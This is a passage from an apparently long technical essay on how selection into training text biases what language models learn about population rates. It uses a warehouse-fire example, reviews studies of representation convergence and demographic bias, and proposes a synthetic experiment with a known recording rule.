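No prompt can remove the condition that a document reached the training data (S=1). The predictor continues a prompt such as "Nobody has ever written about this warehouse:" as it would continue any document that had met this condition. A document with that opening is probably a short story, or perhaps an essay on reporting bias, and its warehouse is more likely to contain something unusual than a representative selection of pallets. The prompt changes P(text | S=1) to P(text | prompt, S=1), which is still conditional on S=1.

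Hubinger and colleagues describe this as the difference between conditioning on facts and conditioning on observations. A user can condition a model on a camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond actually being there. A prompt can't condition the model on something that could never have entered the training data. They met a similar problem when they tried to get predictions of the future. Models tended to continue an article dated 2050 as a present-day text that claims to be from 2050, and a version of GPT-3.5 often classified news articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic. They call this evidence preliminary, and the classifications were erratic, since the same article could be classified as inauthentic when dated 2050 and authentic again when dated 2100.

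A recorded text can discuss unrecorded things. An ordinary research paper could contain the sentence "18 of the 9,347 warehouses that nobody wrote about burned". A predictor that had worked out the number from the brigade's report and the property register could therefore state it. The user would get the model's inference about the missing warehouses rather than a sample of them, and that inference would be as good as its world model.

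### Whether models converge on reality

A more hopeful argument is that sufficiently capable models end up with the right world model whatever data they learn from. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The evidence comes from representations, the lists of numbers that a model uses internally to encode its inputs. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicts text, the more its representations of captions resemble a vision model's representations of the matching pictures. Similarly, a map of colours derived from which colour words appear together in text is roughly the same as one derived from which colours appear together in images, and both resemble the map from human perception.

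They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best representation, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world:

1. The world is a series of events. Each kind of data turns every event into exactly one observation, and different events into different observations.
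2. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs matched at random. At its best, it represents them so that the similarity of a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

3. Because each observation stands for one event, two pictures have the same PMI as the two sentences about the same events. Image models and text models therefore arrive at the same similarities.

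The first step fails for the warehouse corpus because 9,347 warehouses produce no observation. In the region, fires are 2.8 times as common with old wiring as they are overall, so the PMI between old wiring and fire is 1.02. In the corpus, they are 2.0 times as common, which gives a PMI of 0.67, and a model trained on the documents would converge on that value. The four PMI values for the two kinds of wiring and the two outcomes combine to give the log odds ratio, which is 1.65 in both the region and the corpus because selection on outcomes does not change it in general.

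Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if observations lose information or involve chance, and that the hypothesis needs data that are "sufficiently lossless and diverse". They expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, not to remove them. But they do not account for selection when they write that, as data grow, models that reduce their loss on the dataset also reduce their loss on reality. For warehouses with old wiring, changing the predicted fire rate from 5% to 48.6% lowers the average loss on the documents but raises the average loss on the region's actual warehouses from 0.20 to 0.67.

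A later theorem makes the missing assumption easier to see. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that, for one family of learning objectives, models trained on different kinds of data learn the same representations up to a rotation. The theorem assumes that different states of the world always look different in the data, and that the states behind every kind of data come from the same distribution. The warehouse documents satisfy the first assumption for wiring and fire, since each document reports both truthfully. They violate the second, because 24.8% of the documents report a fire but only 1.8% of the warehouses had one. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) raises a separate objection to the theorem, which is that if the model learns from pairs of views of the same state, so many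 solutions are optimal that two trained models may have nothing in common.

The measured convergence is weaker than the hypothesis suggests. The usual test finds an item's ten nearest neighbours among the pictures and among the captions, and measures the share that match. The best score in the original paper was 0.16 out of 1, on a collection of 1,024 picture-caption pairs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, got 0.135 on that collection with one pair of models, and 0.008 after enlarging it to 15 million. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, and agreement held steady when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. One caption can also fit many pictures, and agreement fell when they allowed several valid matches for each item. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the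 details differently. They also found that the trend towards greater alignment levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds instead that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, attribute most of the reported similarity in overall structure to the models' width and depth, but the agreement between near neighbours survives their correction.

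None of these tests would detect a wrong fire rate, because they compare models with each other. Press photographers go to the same fires as reporters, so an image model trained on the photographs and a text model trained on the articles could agree perfectly while both greatly overestimate the fire rate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. For a text corpus, that includes the writers, the crawler and the filters as well as the warehouses.

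### What each readout could deliver

The table assumes that recording depends on fire alone, and that the predictor has learned everything its corpus determines.

| Statistic | What identifies it | Readout that could deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire rate among recorded old-wiring warehouses (48.6%) | The reports | Plain completion |
| Old wiring's share of fires (55.6%) | The reports | Plain completion, keeping only texts about fires |
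| Odds ratio (5.21) | The reports | Plain completion, from all four combinations of wiring and outcome |
| Fire rate for old wiring (5%) | The reports and the brigade's total, or a full register | Completion of a register line, or a stated estimate; plain completion only if the user knows r |
| Fire rate among unrecorded warehouses (0.19%) | The reports, the brigade's total and the number of warehouses | Stated estimate |
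| Effect of rewiring, in the example with timber roofs (1.6 points) | The reports with roof types, the brigade's total, and the assumption that nothing else confounds the comparison | Stated estimate |

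## Comparing the world, the corpus and trained models

A predictor that matched the 653 reports perfectly would follow the words "old wiring" with a fire 48.6% of the time. A researcher needs three numbers for the same statistic to find out what real models do: its value in the population, its frequency in the training text and the model's answer. An answer that matches the text but not the population suggests that the model has reproduced the selection bias, while one that matches the population suggests that something else in the text or the training has corrected it. Surveys are public and models are easy to question, but few developers release their training text, so most studies lack the second number.

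### Pronouns and dates

McMilin chose a statistic whose population value is already known. About half of the teenagers alive in 1801 were girls, and the same was true in 2001. But Wikipedia mostly covers people who had the resources to become well known, and women had less access to those resources in the past. In McMilin's graph, access depends on both date and gender, and a further arrow runs from access to S:

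date → access ← gender

Access is a collider and S is downstream of it, so date and gender are related in the corpus even though they are unrelated in the general population. Suppose that, of every 100,000 men and 100,000 women born in 1801, nine men and one woman have a biography, and that for those born in 1951 the numbers are six men and four women. Women's share of the biographies rises from 10% to 40%, while their share of births stays at about half.

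The test sentences had a hidden pronoun, as in "___ was a teenager, in 1953", and didn't reveal the person's gender. Gender affects the pronoun and, through access, also affects S, so a path between the pronoun and S stays open even when the sentence is held fixed. The pronoun's distribution therefore fails the recovery test of Bareinboim and colleagues, and the corpus alone can't determine how often the pronoun should be female.

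McMilin gave the sentences to BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that learn by filling in hidden words. McMilin combined two word orders, five verb forms and six life stages to make 60 sentences for each date between 1801 and 2001. The models linked later dates with female pronouns. They also linked pronouns to countries, which McMilin had ordered by a gender equality ranking. The larger and smaller versions of each model showed no clear difference.

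*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) reports an earlier, smaller experiment that compared RoBERTa with BERT. RoBERTa's training text included web pages that Reddit users had linked to and BERT's did not, so one kind of selection probably affected RoBERTa but not BERT. When the names of Reddit forums were put into similar sentences, the association between forum names and pronouns was five to ten times weaker in BERT. The comparison is only suggestive, because many forum names are themselves gendered and RoBERTa also had more training text of other kinds.

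The results for dates show that word probabilities can differ from population frequencies in the direction that the graph predicts. They don't show that selection caused the difference, since McMilin assumed the pattern in the corpus without counting it. Older writers also used "he" for people in general, which could produce the same trend even if every woman had a biography. A model that represented the population correctly might still fill in "he" for 1801, because its task is to predict text. The evidence is also early and comes from models that are very small by current standards.

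### Diseases and race

In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) compared figures for diseases from the world, a corpus and trained models. They searched RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, for mentions of 18 diseases. They then counted the race terms within 50 words on either side of each mention.

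| | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of race terms near diseases | 37.7% | 45.7% | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Share of US population | 57.8% | 12.1% | 5.9% | 18.7% |
| First row divided by second | 0.65 | 3.8 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

Some of these diseases are more common in some groups than in others, so population shares are a rough standard. Hansen and colleagues also compared the counts with each disease's actual distribution in the United States. Black people were over-represented for every disease except hepatitis B.

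The ratio of Black to White terms near disease mentions is 5.8 times the ratio in the population, but the cause is hard to determine because only 8% of the mentions had a race term nearby. Writers could be covering ill Black people 5.8 times as often as ill White people, relative to their shares of the population. They could also be covering everyone equally and mentioning race 5.8 times as often when the patient is Black. Hansen and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation, that writers tend to treat White as the default and leave it unstated. In that case, the corpus would include White patients but often omit their race. Some of the count may also come from "black" as a colour.

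The model's answers came from an earlier study in which researchers asked GPT-4 to write cases of each disease. GPT-4 over-represented Black patients even more than the corpus did, especially for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV/AIDS, lupus and sarcoidosis. The request could explain some of this difference, because if 60% of a disease's mentions concern one group, a model that always describes the most typical patient will choose that group every time.

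Tuberculosis is harder to explain this way. Compared with actual cases, Hispanic patients are under-represented in the text about tuberculosis but over-represented in the cases GPT-4 generates. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a strong association from a small part of its training text, or learn it indirectly through a third concept such as poverty. RedPajama also isn't GPT-4's training corpus, which OpenAI has not released.

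One small study compared ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on notes from a Boston hospital, with those notes. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) changed the patient's race and gender in 98 sentences from the notes and measured how the model's probabilities for certain words changed. Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction to the differences in word frequency in the notes. For example, "refused" appears about twice as often in the notes of Black patients as in those of White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men.

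Soetan concludes that the bias comes mostly from the model rather than its training data, but the evidence is weak. If the directions were random, 21 or more of the 32 comparisons would disagree about 5.5% of the time, even if all the comparisons were independent. The paper also gives the number of significant findings as 17 in one place and 32 in another. Soetan sorted the notes by the race in the hospital's admission records, while the model was trained only on the text. If a note doesn't mention race, the model can't learn from it how doctors write about patients of that race.

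### Ten surveys of the United States

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović, Bareinboim and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test that compares models directly with the population, without examining the corpus. The test uses ten official or academic datasets on subjects such as health, income, drug use and crime. It has 75 tasks about how an outcome varies with one characteristic, such as marijuana use by age, and 94 about how an outcome varies with two to five characteristics.

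The researchers questioned the models in two ways. In the first, they asked about one person: "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" If the model gives the letter for "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the letter for "no" 0.03, its estimate is 0.01/0.04, or 25%. In the second, they asked for the probability itself and offered 22 answers: 0%, 100% and twenty brackets of five percentage points each. They took the midpoint of the bracket the model chose as its estimate.

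To score a task, they add up the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all the answers, and average this distance D over the groups in proportion to their size. They then compare it with the distance for two estimates that require no knowledge:

$$\text{score}=100\times\max\left(1-\frac{D_{\text{model}}}{\min\{D_{\text{uniform}},\,D_{0/1}\}},\;0\right)$$

The uniform estimate makes every answer equally likely. The 0/1 estimate, which applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, gives 0% to anything that happens to less than half of the population and 100% to anything else. These were the best average scores among the openly available models:

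| | One characteristic | Two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Question about one person | 22 | 17 |
| Question about the probability | 41 | 33 |

The scores in the first row may be low because the models give the most likely answer instead of the rate, a distinction that Wagner and Abend draw. If fewer than half of the people in every group have used marijuana, a model that puts full probability on "no" scores 0, even if it has learned every rate exactly.

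Asking for the probability avoids this and roughly doubles the scores, but scores for rare outcomes are still too low. In the warehouse region, a model that gave the corpus rates of 48.6% and 15.4% would rightly score 0. But a model that had learned the true rates of 5% and 1% would have to choose brackets whose midpoints are off by 2.5 and 1.5 points. It would score about 6, because the rule compares it with a constant answer of 0%, which is already close to the truth.

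Plečko and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, on 63 of the harder tasks, and both did better than the open models. But an estimate that used the true overall rate for every group scored 46, and they note that taking this as the baseline would bring every model's score close to 0. Anyone with one outside total of this kind, like the fire brigade's, could do about as well as the models without knowing anything about individual groups.

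The models did best on arrests, the census, college degrees and occupations. The exact tables for three of these four are on official websites, which suggests that published statistics may help. A separate check found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. On 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored 0, it still scored 0 when it could search the web.

### Stated estimates and sampled answers

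Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used opinion surveys to test how the method of questioning affects the result. They asked five models how groups such as Democrats, or the people of a particular country, would answer survey questions. They took each model's estimate from percentages it stated, from a sequence of 30 simulated answers it wrote, or from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. The table gives the average total variation distance between the estimated and real distributions of answers, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match.

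| Model | Stated percentages | Thirty simulated answers | Letter probabilities | Letter probabilities, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

Assuming that all answers were equally likely would give a distance of 0.363, so the letter probabilities were less accurate than that assumption. Lack of knowledge about opinions is only part of the problem, because the letter probabilities were also badly wrong when Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin landed heads and asked it to simulate one toss. The model could still state the right probability and write a sequence of tosses with about the right share of heads.

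The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the same power and then rescales them to sum to 1. It halves GPT-4's error, bringing it close to that of its stated percentages, but barely reduces Llama's. GPT-4's letter probabilities therefore contained much of the information but put too much weight on the most likely answer.

Temperature scaling can't repair selection, and the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) show why. For an outcome with two values, temperature scaling multiplies the log odds by a constant, while outcome-dependent selection adds a constant. Both errors fit into one equation:

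$$\ln\text{odds}_{\text{model}}=a\,\ln\text{odds}_{\text{world}}+b$$

Too much weight on the favourite answer raises a above 1. In the warehouse corpus, a is exactly 1 and b is ln 18, or 2.89. The log odds of a fire rise from −2.94 to −0.05 for old wiring and from −4.60 to −1.70 for new. Temperature scaling would have to multiply the log odds by 54 to turn 48.6% into 5%, which would reduce the 15.4% for new wiring to practically zero. A study with rates for many groups could distinguish these two errors by estimating a and b separately.

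Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared three models with answers from 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the stated percentages scored between 0.843 and 0.875 and the letter probabilities between 0.765 and 0.804. The stated percentages scored higher because they were spread more evenly, like the real answers, though slightly more evenly than those. They were only about as good as the letter probabilities at identifying a country's most common answer, a weakness that an average distance can hide.

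When one model wasn't told to imitate any country, its stated percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than in almost any other country, although its training data contained hardly any Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion was divided almost equally between the available answers, so a model that spread its percentages evenly would match it by default. Liu and colleagues also found that on 37% of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest letter probability, so the stated percentages don't reliably show which answer the model will give.

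The same problem affects tests of newer models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on data from economic games and a personality test. The models predicted one person at a time, and the researchers compared the pooled predictions with the pooled human answers. Even the best result on each task was, on average, 4.6 times as far from the human data as random variation in those data would explain. The leading general-purpose models' predictions also varied too little, with a standard deviation between 0.53 and 0.70 times the human one.

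Pooling the best guess for each person also reduces variety, so good individual predictions would produce this pattern. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, had 93% of the human variety. It ranked second for matching the population but 18th for predicting individuals. The benchmark therefore measures how models simulate people, but it can't measure what rate they would state for a population.

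### Asking for a whole population

Two other recent studies examine many characteristics of a population together. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to invent respondents to a 2023 health survey in Colorado and Mississippi. The models generated 75 respondents at a time, with 14 characteristics each, until there were as many as in the real survey, which had 6,220 in Colorado and 3,044 in Mississippi.

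The study measures error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The averages for the two models in the two states ranged from 0.022 to 0.046. For comparison, the region's overall fire rate of 1.8% and the corpus rate of 24.8% have a divergence of 0.10. Both models reproduced the main differences between the states, such as better health in Colorado. Their worst result was for health insurance, at 0.129, partly because they generated far too few uninsured people.

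These errors are fairly small, but the models were prompted to use any information they had learned about the survey they were imitating. Its results are public, so the models may have memorized them. If so, the study shows that the training text contained useful statistics and that the models could use them, but not that the models corrected for anything in ordinary documents. Anderson and colleagues consider the invented records a possible supplement to real surveys but not a replacement.

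A model can also get the average right and the differences between groups wrong. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, divided World Values Survey respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They asked models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, to answer four questions as a member of each group, and measured three things:

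- *accuracy*, or how close the model's answers are to each group's real answers;
- *adaptability*, or whether the model's groups differ from one another as much as the real groups do;
- *structure*, or whether the same pairs of groups are similar or different.

Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method, the median accuracy was about 0.83 out of 1, but the median structure was about 0.06. The differences between groups in the models' answers had almost no relation to the differences between the real groups.

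Outcome-dependent selection alone is unlikely to cause the low structure scores. It adds the same amount to every group's log odds, so the groups have the same order of risk in the corpus as in the world. The low scores suggest some other fault, such as documents that leave out people's characteristics or a model that hasn't learned the differences in its text. Small groups also have noisy survey results, which would lower the score even for a perfect model.

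da Silva and colleagues then trained six of the models further on Mexican survey answers to other questions. For Mexico, the average answer moved closer to the real one, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overall fidelity score fell by 0.010. The additional training used national figures, and these can correct an average without revealing who differs from whom.

### Why these results don't reveal the recording rule

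Suppose that three models each give a fire rate of 20% for warehouses with old wiring, when the true rate is 5%. The first learned a rate of 48.6% from news reports and adjusted it for the news media's tendency to report fires, but not by enough. The second learned the correct rate, but its later training taught it to avoid extreme numbers. The third reproduces a published figure from another country. Checking the models against the fire authority's register would show the same error in all three, but only the first model's error comes from how this region's warehouses entered the corpus.

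Researchers can sometimes rule out some of these explanations. Plečko and colleagues tested several models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions scored as well or better on average, so instruction tuning doesn't explain the low scores. But researchers can't measure r by comparing a model with a survey, because the comparison doesn't show what was in the training text.

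### An experiment with a known recording rule

A researcher could avoid these problems by inventing the world as well as the corpus. The units should be made-up objects with made-up faults, since any existing model has already read about real fires, but the warehouse numbers can serve as the design. A computer generates a hundred regions, or a million units, with the rates of the first table, and writes a short factual report about each one. The researcher then selects reports by a chosen rule and trains several copies of the same model on different selections:

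| Training text | Plain completion for old wiring | Stated estimate if the model counts documents | Stated estimate if it combines the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,300 reports chosen at random | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 65,300 reports chosen by the original rule | 48.6% | 48.6% | Not determined |
| The same, plus the total of 18,000 fires in a million warehouses | 48.6% | 48.6% | 5% |
| The same reports, plus an editor's account of the rule | 48.6% | 48.6% | 5% |

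The second row can't test whether the model recovers the true population statistics, because the alternative region described earlier would produce the same reports and therefore the same model.

The third row is the most informative, because different mistakes lead to different answers. A model that counts documents will give 48.6%, and one that just repeats the official total will give 1.8%. A model has to combine the total with the reports to reach 5%. The researcher should include the total in many differently worded documents, since a model might not learn a number that appears only once among 65,300 reports. The other copies need the same number of irrelevant documents, so that the amount of text is the same.

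Changing r while keeping the world the same would show how much of the distortion each answer contains. With r at 1, 5, 18 and 50, the share of old-wiring reports that describe a fire would be 5%, 21%, 49% and 72%. The researcher could then fit

$$\ln\text{odds}_{\text{model}}=\ln\text{odds}_{\text{world}}+\beta\,\ln r$$

If β is 1, the model repeats the corpus rate, and if β is 0, its answer doesn't depend on the recording rule. A stated estimate of 20% when r is 18 would give a β of 0.54, meaning the model had removed a little less than half of the distortion. Plain completion should give a β of 1 in every case. If it didn't, the model would not have learned its training text well enough for the stated estimates to mean much. The researcher should give all the copies the same later training and question them before and after it. A change in the answers that appears in every copy would then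 come from the later training, not the selection.

The first row tests whether a model can combine facts from thousands of separate documents, and an existing experiment suggests that it may not be able to. Plečko and colleagues drew 2,500 people from each of two official surveys and had a language model write a short story about each person that mentioned all the relevant facts. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on these stories. They did not select on the outcome, so the models should have learned the correct rates.

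The training helped little. When the researchers asked about one person, scores did not improve consistently, and some fell sharply. When they asked for probabilities, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on 6 of 10 simple tasks about drug use and 4 of 10 about health. The smaller model improved on 3 of the drug-use tasks and 1 of the health tasks, and got worse on 3 of the health tasks. Neither model improved on any of the 66 tasks that involved several characteristics.

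A wrong answer after training on selected text is evidence about the effect of selection only if the model can learn the rate from unselected text. But this experiment made learning the rate hard, because the stories were few, the models already had other information about drug use and health, and the questions looked nothing like the stories. The researchers didn't report how often the models described drug users when writing new stories, which would have shown whether the models had at least learned the text. The published instructions for the drug stories also list alcohol use twice, the second time with the value for cigarettes, so some stories may have contained false reports.

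Models can learn distributions from more direct training. Huang and colleagues trained two models on about 649,000 examples of human behaviour and improved their match to the population by 46% to 63%. But those examples had the same form as the test questions, so the models didn't have to work out a rate from separate accounts. An invented world could include both this kind of training and training on separate accounts, and its made-up objects would remove the influence of what a model had learned before.

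Experiments on real text can also test the last stages of the recording rule. Developers who publish their whole pipeline, as those of Olmo 3 did, could train two models that differ in a single filter, such as the minimum length that removed short inspection notes in the warehouse example. They could identify which documents the filter deleted and compare both models' answers with official statistics. The difference between the models would measure the effect of that filter, but not the effect of reporters' and editors' earlier choices about what to cover.
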